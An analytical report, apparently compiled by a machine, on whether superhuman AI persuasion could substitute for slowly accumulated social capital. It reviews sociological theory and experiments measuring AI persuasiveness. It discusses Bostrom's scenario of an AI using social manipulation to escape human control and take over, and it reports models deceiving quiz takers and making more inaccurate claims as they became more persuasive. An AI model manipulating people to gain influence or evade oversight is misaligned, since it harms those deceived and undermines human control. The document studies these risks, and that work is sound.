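# Could superhuman persuasion replace slowly built social capital?

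## What social capital does, and the claim that persuasion could replace it

Social capital consists of the resources that a person or group can draw on through lasting relationships of acquaintance, trust and recognition. A lawyer whose old classmates are now judges has some, and so does a shopkeeper whose neighbours will mind the till for an hour. Sociologists borrowed the word "capital" from economics because people invest in these relationships, benefit from them later and lose them through neglect, much as they do with money or machinery. Unlike money, these relationships usually take years to build up.

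Some writers on artificial intelligence think a machine could gain influence without spending years building social capital. They think an AI system far better than any human at persuasion (changing what people believe, want or do by communicating with them, without force or payment) might do so with no contacts, reputation, favours to call in or recognised position. Judging this claim requires an account of what those things do for the people who have them. Sociologists and business scholars developed one in the 1980s, though they were not considering machines.

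### Bourdieu on networks and time

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu distinguished social capital from economic capital (money and property) and cultural capital (education, taste and qualifications). *The Forms of Capital* (Bourdieu, 1986) defines social capital as the sum of the actual and potential resources that come with a durable network of mutual acquaintance and recognition, or more simply, with membership of a group. Some of these networks exist only in practice, through the exchanges that keep them going, while others carry a name, such as that of a family, a school or a party. Membership gives each person the backing of the whole group's resources. Bourdieu calls this backing a "credential" that entitles its holder to credit in the various senses of the word.

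A person's social capital depends on the size of the network they can mobilise and on how much capital each contact holds, so five cabinet ministers may be worth more than five hundred clerks. Bourdieu says he needed the concept to explain why people with almost the same money and education get very unequal returns from them, depending on how far they can use the capital of a family, a club or an elite school's alumni "by proxy".

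To maintain a network, its members have to keep affirming that they recognise one another, through gifts, visits, introductions and conversation. Bourdieu calls this "an unceasing effort of sociability". It takes time, energy and skill, such as knowing who is related to whom and which connections are real. The same effort also produces more for people who already have a lot of social capital. Someone with a well-known name is known to more people than they know, and can turn a chance meeting into a lasting connection that an unknown person would have to work for.

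Bourdieu's account of time matters most for whether persuasion could replace social capital. Money gives immediate access to some goods and services. Others come only through social obligations, which "cannot act instantaneously" unless people established them long before and have maintained them, as if for their own sake. Suppose a man helps a neighbour move house and asks for a loan that same evening. The neighbour will see a trade, and probably a slightly rude one. If he asks three years later, after many small exchanges that nobody counted, the neighbour is likely to feel grateful and glad to help. Bourdieu thinks the time lag helps turn a plain debt into gratitude. If he is right, a more efficient agent could not simply remove the delay as waste. The man also takes a risk, because nobody named a price or a date and the neighbour may never repay him.

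Bourdieu measures the work of turning money into connections in labour-time, meaning the attention, care and concern that someone gives to other people. An AI system that can hold thousands of conversations at once has abundant labour-time but no more calendar time than anyone else, and the argument about gratitude concerns calendar time. Bourdieu doesn't say how much calendar time gratitude needs, and he concedes that writing about concepts for their own sake, outside research, risks being schematic.

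### Four services

In *Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital* (1988), the American sociologist James Coleman defines social capital by its function, much as the word "chair" picks out objects of many shapes by their use. It includes anything in the structure of people's relations that helps them achieve their goals. He describes three forms: obligations, channels of information, and norms that a group can enforce. Coleman insists that social capital, unlike a skill, exists between people rather than inside the person who benefits from it.

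Coleman's best-known example is New York's wholesale diamond market. A merchant will hand another merchant a bag of stones to examine in private, with no formal insurance against the other swapping in a fake. The merchants Coleman describes live in the same part of Brooklyn, attend the same synagogues and marry into one another's families, so a thief would lose family, community and religious ties. Coleman's term for this is "closure", meaning that the people who deal with any one person also deal with one another, so they can share what they know about that person and punish misconduct together. He argues that reputation cannot arise without such links.

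Between them, Bourdieu and Coleman describe at least four separate services that people get from social capital.

Social capital helps people get a hearing. Coleman notes that attention is always scarce, and that people save it by getting news from those they already see for other reasons. He cites a study of a midwestern American city around 1950, in which women with a moderate interest in fashion relied on friends who followed it closely. A stranger with better information would first have to win the attention that a friend already has.

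Social capital also helps people to be believed. The diamond merchant is believed because of his community, and a doctor because of a licence and a track record. In this report, "standing" means the part of social capital that makes others listen to someone, believe them or defer to them, whether it comes from reputation, credentials or office.

People with social capital are also owed cooperation. Coleman compares a favour to a "credit slip" that the giver holds against the receiver. Someone with many slips can call on others for help, provided the people around them honour such debts. Slips earned in one area of life cannot always be used in another, and some favours are never returned.

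Finally, social capital lets people direct others. Coleman's examples are the patriarch of an extended family, who can call in obligations from almost everyone, and the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, who can use accumulated obligations to pass bills that would otherwise stall. Bourdieu adds delegation, in which a group authorises one person to speak and act in its name. Groups often do this, and it gives that person power far out of proportion to what they personally contributed, which they can even use against the group.

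People often have one of these four services without another. A notorious crank may get a hearing everywhere without being believed, and a retired colleague may be owed many favours without being able to give anyone an order. An AI system might likewise obtain one service by talking well and fail to obtain another, so it makes sense to ask about each separately.

### Why some assets take time

In *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, the business scholars Ingemar Dierickx and Karel Cool (1989) asked why some companies stay ahead of rivals who can see exactly what they are doing. The strategy scholar Jay Barney had treated the resources behind a company's success as things it buys in markets. Dierickx and Cool replied that some of the most important ones cannot be bought. A business school known for its teaching cannot buy a reputation for research. A company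 has to cultivate its dealers' loyalty and earn its customers' trust through a history of honest dealing. They cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's point that anyone who has to buy trust already has doubts about the purchase.

Their central distinction is between stocks and flows, which they explain with a bathtub. The water level represents a stock, such as accumulated know-how or trust. The tap is the flow in, and a leak is the flow out. Anyone can open the tap in a second, but the level takes time to rise.

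Doubling the effort for half the time builds a smaller stock than steady effort over the whole time, a problem Dierickx and Cool call "time compression diseconomies." In their illustration, an English lord tells an American visitor that his lawn took good soil, good seed, and daily watering, kept up for five centuries. Similarly, students in a one-year MBA program may learn less than those in a two-year program, even if the school doubles everything except the time.

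Suppose that effort at a rate *f* adds *g(f)* to the stock each year, that zero effort adds nothing, and that each extra unit of effort in a year adds less than the one before. Then *g(2f)* is less than 2*g(f)*, so steady effort over *T* years, which adds *T* × *g(f)*, builds more than double the effort over half the time, which adds (*T*/2) × *g(2f)*. If *g* is the square root, for example, four units of effort a year for two years add 4 to the stock, while the same eight units in a single year add about 2.8.

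Dierickx and Cool list further properties that protect an established holder:

- Large stocks often grow faster, because customers spread the word and success attracts more success. This is Bourdieu's great name again, in commercial dress. A newcomer may also need a critical mass before growth starts at all, as when a manufacturer tries to set up dealers in a new region.
- One stock can depend on another. A company that gets its best ideas from customers' requests will struggle to build know-how if it lacks a service network to hear them.
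- Sometimes nobody knows quite what built the stock, including its owner, and then a rival cannot copy the process.

Stocks also erode because consumers forget brands and new consumers arrive who never knew them. This gives new competitors a chance, since an incumbent's lead shrinks unless it is maintained, though an incumbent with a large stock may be able to maintain its lead cheaply.

The evidence for all this is uneven. Dierickx and Cool support time compression with empirical work on research and development, where crash programmes typically achieve less than slower ones. They cite nothing comparable for trust or reputation, and they warn that many accumulation processes lack the properties they describe. The idea that no one can rush a reputation is therefore, in their paper, a plausible extension of the research and development findings that still needs its own evidence.

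A rival that cannot copy a stock quickly may still make it unnecessary. Dierickx and Cool distinguish imitation, which means accumulating a similar stock, from substitution, which means getting the same result by other means. In the 1980s, Xerox's position in photocopiers rested partly on a large network of service engineers. Instead of building its own network, Canon designed smaller copiers that needed less service, and Xerox's network lost much of its value to customers.

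Xerox's network became only partly obsolete, and Canon used its own stock of research and development in place of the network it lacked. A persuasive AI would be in a similar position. Its skill is a stock that its developers built up in training and that it brings to every conversation. It is unclear whether that stock does the same job as social capital for the "customer", here the person whose attention, belief or help the system is trying to get.

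### Three routes for a newcomer

An agent that arrives without social capital therefore has three ways to get what social capital gives. It can build the stock faster than others do, though time compression is the obstacle. It can find another means to each result, as Canon did when it managed without service engineers. Or it can use someone else's stock. Dierickx and Cool show why buying the stock tends to fail, but Bourdieu describes people routinely borrowing social capital through a family's name, a school's alumni or a mandate to speak for a group. Proposals that an AI work through human proxies take this third approach.

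Substitution requires exceptional persuasion from the first conversation onwards, while borrowing might require fairly little skill if the right person is willing to lend their social capital.

### The argument that persuasion could replace it

The claim that an AI could skip the accumulation is about substitution. Its advocates mostly state it in a sentence or two, but it seems to need these steps:

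1. A new AI system has no network, no track record and no recognised position.
2. People need networks, records and positions because they cannot otherwise win enough attention, belief and cooperation to have influence.
3. A strong enough persuader wins attention, belief and cooperation directly, from the people it communicates with.
4. So a strong enough persuader can gain influence without first accumulating social capital.

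Bourdieu compares a society without capital to roulette, where anyone can win a fortune on the next spin and no earlier spin counts. He says real societies don't work this way because people accumulate capital. Steps 1 to 4 describe someone for whom society would work like roulette.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an influential version of this claim in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists his six "superpowers" that an AI might use to take control of the world. One is social manipulation, which the AI would use to escape human control, gain support and encourage the courses of action it wants. A superpower must substantially exceed the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, so beating the best human persuader would fall far short. Bostrom's case does not depend on persuasion alone, since the list also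 includes hacking, strategy, technology research and making money. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, a reconstruction on a German university's website, likewise includes the premise that a superintelligence could bring any resources, including humans, under its control by "cognitive and physical means".

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of schools of thought about where AI is heading, contains a blunter version of this claim. It describes a superintelligent system that understands people perfectly and can choose exactly the words that will make them do what it wants, so that merely letting it send emails or write tweets "gives it vast power over the world". The passage attributes this power entirely to the system's words and doesn't explain why anyone would open the emails.

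Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in a post of 25 October 2023 that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", with possibly "very strange outcomes" (reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*). If he is right, the persuader in step 3 could arrive before Bostrom's superintelligence. But Altman did not say how far above human level he meant, or in what setting, so the phrase is vague. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems in paid text conversations shifted strangers' political attitudes by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did. AI persuasion is therefore already superhuman in that setting, though still very far from Bostrom's threshold.

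Altman returned to the subject two years later in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen. He worried about models that "accidentally take over the world". If everyone talks to the same model, he said, it might subtly convince them all of something without anyone intending it. This scenario differs from steps 1 to 4 because the model is already widely used and trusted. Altman said that about a tenth of the world was using ChatGPT each week, and that users consistently named it as the technology product they trusted most from a large company. People already consult such a model and believe many of its answers because a company spent years building the product and its reputation.

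Cowen was less worried because, as a professor, he finds people pretty hard to persuade. But his experience is with human persuaders, and the argument is about superhuman ones. Altman said that people trust other people far more than they trust an AI, even where that is irrational. When the two discussed an AI running OpenAI, Altman imagined it making the decisions while he kept the public-facing part of the job, so the AI would still rely on his standing.

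An older dispute about Bostrom's book bears on whether ability can replace accumulation. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a matching gain in power. Bostrom had pointed to the small increase in brain size that preceded humanity's rise, but Davis answered that a much larger increase came earlier and had no such effect. One member of the reading group added that people 20,000 years ago were about as intelligent as people today but had only a fraction of today's capabilities, because they had less accumulated culture. Another replied that those early humans had still spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never managed. Both points seem right, since ability made a difference before culture accumulated, but most of humanity's power came afterward.

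### Persuasion and manipulation

Bostrom's phrase "social manipulation" conflates persuasion with manipulation, which could affect trust differently. Persuasion, as defined above, includes every change someone brings about by communicating. Manipulation works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses rather than by giving them reasons they can inspect. People can manipulate others with words alone, so some persuasion is manipulation.

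Under the definition used here, whether a speaker is giving reasons or manipulating depends on the method, not on the speaker's intentions. The Birmingham page includes a passage in which manipulation can be good if someone uses it for good, and Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind gives the example of persuading people to change bad habits or eat better. A speaker who encourages someone to eat better is giving reasons if they offer figures on heart disease that the listener can check, but is manipulating the listener if they invent a diagnosis, even if the listener becomes healthier as a result.

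Whether someone is persuaded by a sound reason or a lie probably matters little for a single decision, but a great deal for anything that must last. A person who accepted a sound reason still has it a month later, while one who believed a lie may find out and, in a closed network like the diamond merchants', will tell the others. A manipulator can therefore get one signature or payment and end up less trusted than a complete stranger.

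Listeners do not seem to be good at detecting deception during a conversation. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. People detect deception later, if they do, by checking claims and comparing notes, which takes time and some contact with others who dealt with the same speaker. An AI that talks privately to people who have no links to one another would be working in the kind of open structure where Coleman thought reputation could not form. Without closure, the AI would be protected from a bad reputation but also unable to earn a good one.

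### Where the argument could fail

Better persuasion cannot supply all the attention it needs, because a persuader can only influence people who are already paying attention. Some of that attention has to come from elsewhere, such as a platform, an employer, a paid study, or the listener's own decision to open a chatbot.

Step 2 is also open to doubt because it treats social capital as a way to win people over individually. Coleman's account suggests that some social capital doesn't depend on persuasion. The diamond merchant is safe because third parties would punish a thief, whether or not anyone had persuaded the thief to be honest. A parliamentary speaker's power rests on favors that others already owe. A persuader might talk one legislator into a vote, but would have to do so again for every legislator and every bill, against opponents who can call in favors.

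Dierickx and Cool argue that only a stock can carry a credible threat, because a company can change a flow, such as its advertising, whenever it likes. The same reasoning should apply to promises. Talk is a flow, and a brilliant talker can change it faster than anyone. A listener who wonders what the speaker would lose by breaking a promise will look for a stock, such as a reputation, a licence or a position.

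Most of the evidence bears on step 3. How much an AI can change a stranger's views in one conversation shows how strong a persuader the step can reasonably assume. Whether an AI can get an audience without a network, and be believed without a track record, shows how much of that strength remains when listeners aren't paid to stay. Favours, authority and organised action test "cooperation", which covers both being owed help and being able to direct others. They also test step 2. If repeated contact builds lasting trust faster, an AI might acquire social capital quickly and not need to replace it, which would make step 4 irrelevant. Step 1 fails wherever an AI can use or fake the standing of others, because it then starts with some social capital.

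## How far an AI can move a stranger in one conversation

The third step of the argument requires a persuader strong enough to win people over directly. Researchers have measured how persuasive AI systems are, but mostly in text conversations of about ten minutes with strangers who are taking a paid survey. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, the researchers randomly assign them to a persuader or a control group, and everyone rates the statement again. The persuader's effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points ("points" from here on).

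### A contest with paid experts

Hackenburg and colleagues ran what is probably the hardest test so far of AI against human persuaders. Their four experiments, conducted between October 2025 and May 2026, included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, each of these people discussed one of ten British policy proposals with a human or an AI, without being told which. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a nonpolitical topic. A typical persuasive conversation lasted six exchanges and 14 minutes. The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all instructed to persuade by supplying information.

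The human persuaders were far stronger than the usual online volunteers. Besides 132 ordinary workers from a survey platform, they included the 87 best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations. Another 56 were competitive debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which proposals to argue and did about eight hours of paid research. Like the canvassers and the top tournament performers, they competed for a top prize of £1,000. Later, 43 of the debaters tried again after eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them chat with the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations.

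| Persuader | Shift against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| AI, first two experiments | about 13.9 | |

Including the third experiment lowers the AI's own effect by about a point, and the first four leads in the table use that lower figure. The last lead compares the coached debaters with the AI in the debaters' own experiment.

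Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human persuader, and even the best, a coached debater, reached only 9.9 points, four fewer than the AI. Persuaders within the same human group differed surprisingly little, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various human groups.

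In the fourth experiment, the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional canvassers tried to get people to donate to Save the Children out of a £1 bonus. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. More people gave after talking to the AI, and those who gave were more generous. The canvassers' effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the gap of nearly 15 pence is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, the donations came from a small bonus that people had only just been promised, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the results may differ for larger or recurring donations.

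On policy issues, the AI's lead is roughly four to eight points, depending on which human persuader it is compared with. How this affects the argument depends a good deal on how the AI persuades people.

### Where the lead comes from

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. This count, which includes both true and false claims, is called claim density.

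To find out whether this volume was responsible, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI that had to write at human length and speed. They made it wait about 92 seconds before each reply. Length was harder to control, because models told to write 50 words tend to write 40 or 70, so the researchers corrected the instruction every day. If *E* is the average length they wanted, *M* the average so far and *p* the share of the conversations already collected, the new target was

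(*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*).

For example, if the aim is 50 words and the first half of the conversations averaged 60, the model gets a target of 40 for the second half.

Under these limits the AI made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its effect fell by 4.2 points. That put it level with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points, give or take about 1.7. Conversations with the slow AI had almost exactly as many exchanges as those with the fast one, so the drop wasn't due to people leaving earlier. People's ratings of the strength of their partner's arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points. Their ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by about half as much, and they found the slower AI more human.

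The lead that Hackenburg and colleagues measured therefore came from how quickly the AI could present relevant material. When it had to write as briefly and as slowly as a person, it did only as well as the best humans they could find and train. This gives no evidence of a new kind of influence. The experimental software also disabled pasting for everyone, so humans who could paste prepared paragraphs might close some of the gap. The result rather weakens the claim that superhuman persuasion could replace social capital, because a minister's old friend gets a hearing and a favour for reasons that have little to do with how quickly the friend can present facts.

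The throughput explanation has two weaknesses. First, the claim counts don't quite fit it. Coaching raised the debaters from about three claims per conversation to between four and five, which improved their results by only one point, a statistically doubtful gain. Yet with those four or five claims they matched an AI that was making 12. Either the debaters got more out of each claim, or the count is partly a proxy for something else, such as length. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three readings that their data cannot separate: each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to contain the one argument that works on a given listener, or a long list may simply look like a strong case. Second, the donation experiment had no slowed-down AI, so although throughput explains the lead on attitudes, nobody has shown that it explains the lead on money.

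A rival explanation is that AI systems sound surer of themselves. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question. Some took it alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either a human or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers could win money for accuracy, and human persuaders could win money for persuading them. People chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, against 59.9% for human persuaders. Claude's lead was larger for wrong answers (45.7% against 35.4%) than for right ones (88.6% against 85.1%).

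With nobody misleading them, solo quiz takers got 70% of answers right. Accuracy fell to 62% when humans tried to deceive people and to 55% when Claude did. People still mostly gave the right answer, even against a superhuman deceiver and on questions they often couldn't answer with confidence. Claude's advantage over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each later question, while the humans' success held steady.

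Liu and colleagues suspect that Claude's confident style made it more persuasive. But its messages were also more than twice as long as the humans', so length could account for this result as well. Hackenburg and colleagues counted expressions of certainty in their own conversations. The AI used fewer intensifying words than the humans did, and adjusting for such language did not reduce its lead. Sounding confident may help in a trivia quiz, where people often have little else to go on, but it doesn't seem to explain why the AI beat the debaters.

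### What makes one model more persuasive than another

If the advantage comes from volume, better models might gain by improving that volume or by finding another method. In their 2025 paper, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested most of the obvious ways to make an AI more persuasive. They ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues, and compared people who talked to a persuasive AI with people who had no persuasive conversation.

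A 200-word message from OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them about 3 points further. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive or customised messages over a generic one. Its studies were much smaller, so the later result probably deserves more weight on the effect of interaction.

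A developer's choices in post-training can affect a model's persuasiveness more than a hundredfold increase in computing power. Post-training is the further training that developers apply after a model has learned from its main body of text. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with about 1.6 more points of persuasion. On that trend, a model with a hundred times the training compute of the largest then available would gain 3.2 points on a base of 10.6. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and apparently the same size, differed by 3.5 points, and the difference between them was in their post-training.

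The researchers then tried their own post-training. Teaching open models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier dialogues made no measurable difference. They got better results by training a separate model on about 56,000 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the listener. At every turn, they had the persuader draft at least 12 replies and sent the one with the best predicted score. This added 2.3 points to open models that had started at 7.3, but only about 0.6 to commercial models that were already close to 10. It also brought a small open model that could run on a laptop up to the level of the earlier GPT-4o. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites an even smaller system from 2022, with at most 500 million parameters and a donation rate of 67%, although a rate alone is hard to compare with effects measured against a control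 group.

The model's instructions also made a difference. Of eight strategies, telling it to supply facts and evidence worked best, at 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The plain instruction did better than two techniques that campaigners rate well, moral reframing (recasting a position in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (a long, non-judgemental exchange about personal experience). Perhaps these techniques work less well when a machine attempts them. Warmth has had weak results in other AI experiments too. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes studies in which researchers varied an AI's emotional language and apparent personality in conversations about charitable giving. This changed people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on their donations.

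The evidence on personalisation bears most directly on the idea of a machine that understands people perfectly and picks exactly the right words, and the largest experiment gives that idea very little support. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their 2025 models the listener's starting opinion and the listener's own explanation of it, and in some versions nine further facts such as age and party. They also trained models on such data. The average gain from personalisation was 0.4 points, and no method gained as much as 1. Choosing the perfect words for each person can only be powerful if people differ a lot in which words move them. The small gain suggests that they don't, at least on political issues, or that the 2025 models were bad at exploiting the differences. The question is still open, since *Sensed but Not Told* lists findings on both sides, including one in which GPT-4 outdid human debaters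 when it had its opponent's demographic details.

Most of these gains came with lower accuracy. Across all conditions, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the rate was about 12.5 points lower for the newer and more persuasive GPT-4o than for its predecessor, and instructions to use information lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 78% to 62%. The false claims themselves do not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to fabricate evidence, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. When a model has to produce many claims, it apparently either runs out of true ones or stops checking whether they are true.

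Finally, the team estimated that combining the best model, prompt, training and personalisation would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. The combined system would make about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of them would be inaccurate.

### Candidates people already know

Candidates for high office may be a harder test than policy proposals, because most people have thought little about most proposals. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had AI models argue for one of the two leading candidates before national elections in three countries. In the United States, 2,306 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, then rated their preference between the two on a 0–100 scale. The two groups ended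 up 2.9 points apart. The gap was 10.0 points in Canada and 9.9 in Poland.

These figures are not comparable with the ones above, because both groups talked to an advocate and there was no neutral control group. The 2.9-point gap means each advocate moved people by roughly half that. Opponents moved more, with likely Trump voters shifting 3.9 points towards Harris after talking to her advocate, Czarnek told *Science in Poland*. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, described the American result to *Scientific American* as "not a huge effect", though bigger than one would expect from campaign advertising. But Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at under one point.

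Lin and colleagues also tested the role of information directly, by telling the models to avoid facts and evidence. This cut the gap between the two groups by 5.9 points in Canada, to about 4, and by 7.7 points in Poland, to about 2. Removing personalisation in Poland made no reliable difference. So a different team, with different targets, came to much the same conclusion about what persuades people.

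The most obvious explanation for the much smaller American effect is that everyone already had a view of Harris and Trump. One referee wrote in the peer review file of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025) that presidential nominees are among the best-known figures in politics, and that opinions of Trump in particular seem hard to shift. The comparison between countries can't establish this explanation on its own, because the countries also differ in their party systems and in how bitterly divided their voters are, and the experiments differed in design.

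An experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure is better evidence because it tested a different topic in the same country as the presidential experiment. The measure would have legalised certain psychedelic drugs, which few voters can have studied closely. Strong opponents who talked to an AI moved 14.8 points towards support compared with a control group. Among people without strong views, those who heard the case for the measure and those who heard the case against it ended up 22.7 points apart. The groups were small (99 and 193 people), so the estimates are imprecise, but both are several times the presidential figure.

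In the same experiment, strong opponents became 17 points more favourable to legal psychedelics, but their views on legal cannabis did not measurably change. Someone who relied on conversation alone would apparently have to persuade people again on the next issue, even a closely related one, whereas an old friend's goodwill is less tied to a single issue.

### Is there a ceiling?

Several of these results suggest that persuasion may be approaching a limit. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points among people who started out fairly opposed to the proposal and 3.7 points among those who started out fairly favourable, though the second group also had less room left on the scale. The lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more, so knowledge reduces the AI's advantage but doesn't come close to removing it.

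Hackenburg and colleagues found that each doubling of the number of claims added roughly the same number of points to the persuasive effect. Two comparisons from their figures give rough estimates of that number. The normal AI made 37 claims to the slowed-down AI's 12, which is about 1.6 doublings, and its effect was 4.2 points larger, or 2.6 per doubling. The coached debaters made four or five claims, about three doublings fewer than the normal AI, and their effect was 4.1 points smaller, or 1.4 per doubling. Another doubling, to 74 claims, would then raise the AI's effect from about 14 points to between 15 and 17. Adding ten points would take more than 500 claims in total, even at the higher rate.

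Additional claims seem to add less persuasion as their number grows. The 2025 experiments suggested a constant gain of 0.3 points per extra claim, but their conversations averaged under six claims. At that rate, going from 12 claims to 37 should have added 7.5 points, nearly twice the actual gain.

The listener's time sets a further limit. Six or seven replies of 294 words come to about 1,900 words. At a fairly typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, they take eight minutes to read in a conversation lasting 14, and the listener also has to think and type. The AI could perhaps fit in half as much again in that time, but not ten times as much. Its advantage over the debaters was throughput, which is now close to the most a listener can take in. Longer conversations would help if people were willing to have them, and so might claims that take fewer words.

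Model size follows a similar curve, with each additional 1.6 points requiring ten times as much computing power as the last. The newer models of 2026 had an information prompt and issues that the debaters had picked for being easy to argue, but they did not exceed the 15.9 points that the 2025 team had estimated for the best combination of older ones. The two studies used different control groups, so this comparison is only a hint.

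All of this concerns telling a stranger many relevant points quickly, in writing, on a single occasion. On policy questions, that method probably has a limit in the high teens, with a higher limit among people who start out opposed and a much lower one where everyone has already made up their mind. There is much less evidence on whether a similar limit applies to every possible persuader.

There may be a limit to how far one conversation can move someone. The 2025 paper by Hackenburg and colleagues cites influential theories of communication on which human persuadability has hard psychological limits. The human results are consistent with this, since picking the best tenth of 1,154 contestants gained only 2.5 points over ordinary workers. If talent made a great difference in these conversations, a tournament of that size should have turned up someone extraordinary. The cleverer psychological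 strategies also failed, as one would expect if there were no especially powerful technique to find.

On the other hand, a future system might get past the present plateau by some means that nobody has tested, just as an AI got past the human one. Champion debaters, professionals and coached champions all clustered just below 10 points, which suggested a ceiling there. An AI then reached 14 merely by writing more, and faster, so the apparent limit of human psychology was partly a limit on how much people could type. The search for new means has also been fairly shallow. The best training method of 2025 only chose among a dozen or so drafts written under a single strategy, and the researchers thought that choosing across strategies would probably do better.

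These experiments are also a weak test of manipulation, because nearly all of them told the model to offer information. The limits they found on what facts can do in 14 minutes may not apply to deception or flattery. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which extends the tests reported with Google's Gemini 3 Pro model, tries to fill that gap. It covers public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India, gives some decisions real stakes, and measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from whether they work.

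So the third step of the argument can assume a persuader a few points better than the best humans at changing a stranger's opinion of a policy. Assuming much more than that isn't absurd, but it means guessing about methods that don't exist yet, and extrapolating the curves measured so far doesn't support it.

### What an average can't tell us

Even a precise average doesn't show how many people moved or how far. A mean shift of 14 points could come from everybody moving by 14, or from one person in seven moving from 0 to 100 while the other six stay put. A randomised experiment cannot fully settle how the movement was distributed, because it compares groups, and researchers never observe the same person both with and without the conversation.

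Another referee on the election study asked whether people had changed sides or had merely slipped from 100 to 98. Some had changed sides. Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote that day, and in the United States the share who chose Harris was 3.1 points higher among those who had talked with the AI arguing for her than among those who had talked with the one arguing for Trump. In Canada the corresponding figures were 8.4 points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre. The 48% conversion rate in the British experiments also shows that many people crossed the midpoint, although a move from 45 to 55 is enough for that.

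These experiments would probably miss rare, extreme responses. If one listener in 5,000 would do something drastic after a conversation with an AI, such as hand over a company's passwords, a study with 6,923 participants would probably include only one or two such people. Even if they moved the full 100 points, they would add about 0.02 points to the average, which is too little to detect. The experiments also only asked people to move a slider or give up part of £1, not to do anything drastic. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an AI's effects on attitudes and on political behaviour can be unrelated, so the size of the shift on the slider is poor evidence of whether anyone would respond drastically.

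People who are unusually easy to persuade matter more for AI persuasion than for human persuasion, because an AI can hold enough conversations to find them. That would help a fraudster, who doesn't mind who pays. It is much less useful to someone who needs a particular judge, minister or supplier to agree, which is what social capital is usually used for. In those cases, the relevant figure is the effect on a well-informed person with settled views, and on present evidence AI persuades such people least.

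## Getting an audience without a network

Participants in these experiments kept listening to the AI partly because the researchers were paying them. Outside an experiment, anyone who wants to change a judge's mind first has to get the judge to open an email or take a call. Contacts can help with this, for example when a mutual friend makes an introduction or a colleague is at the same meeting. An AI with no network has to find listeners some other way, and its influence depends on how many it finds as well as on how persuasive it is.

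### Reach, engagement and effect

A persuader's total influence on a population is roughly a product:

people reached × share who engage × effect per conversation

Suppose a persuader contacts 10,000 people, 5% of them reply, and the conversation moves each of those 500 by 10 points on a 100-point scale. The total shift is 5,000 points, equivalent to moving 50 people from 0 to 100 or all 10,000 by half a point.

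Because the factors multiply, doubling persuasiveness gains no more than doubling the number of people reached or the share of them who answer. The persuasive effect also has to be measured in people who choose to engage. Paid survey-takers may be a poor guide to them, since they have agreed to sit through the conversation whatever its topic.

### The price of a stranger's attention

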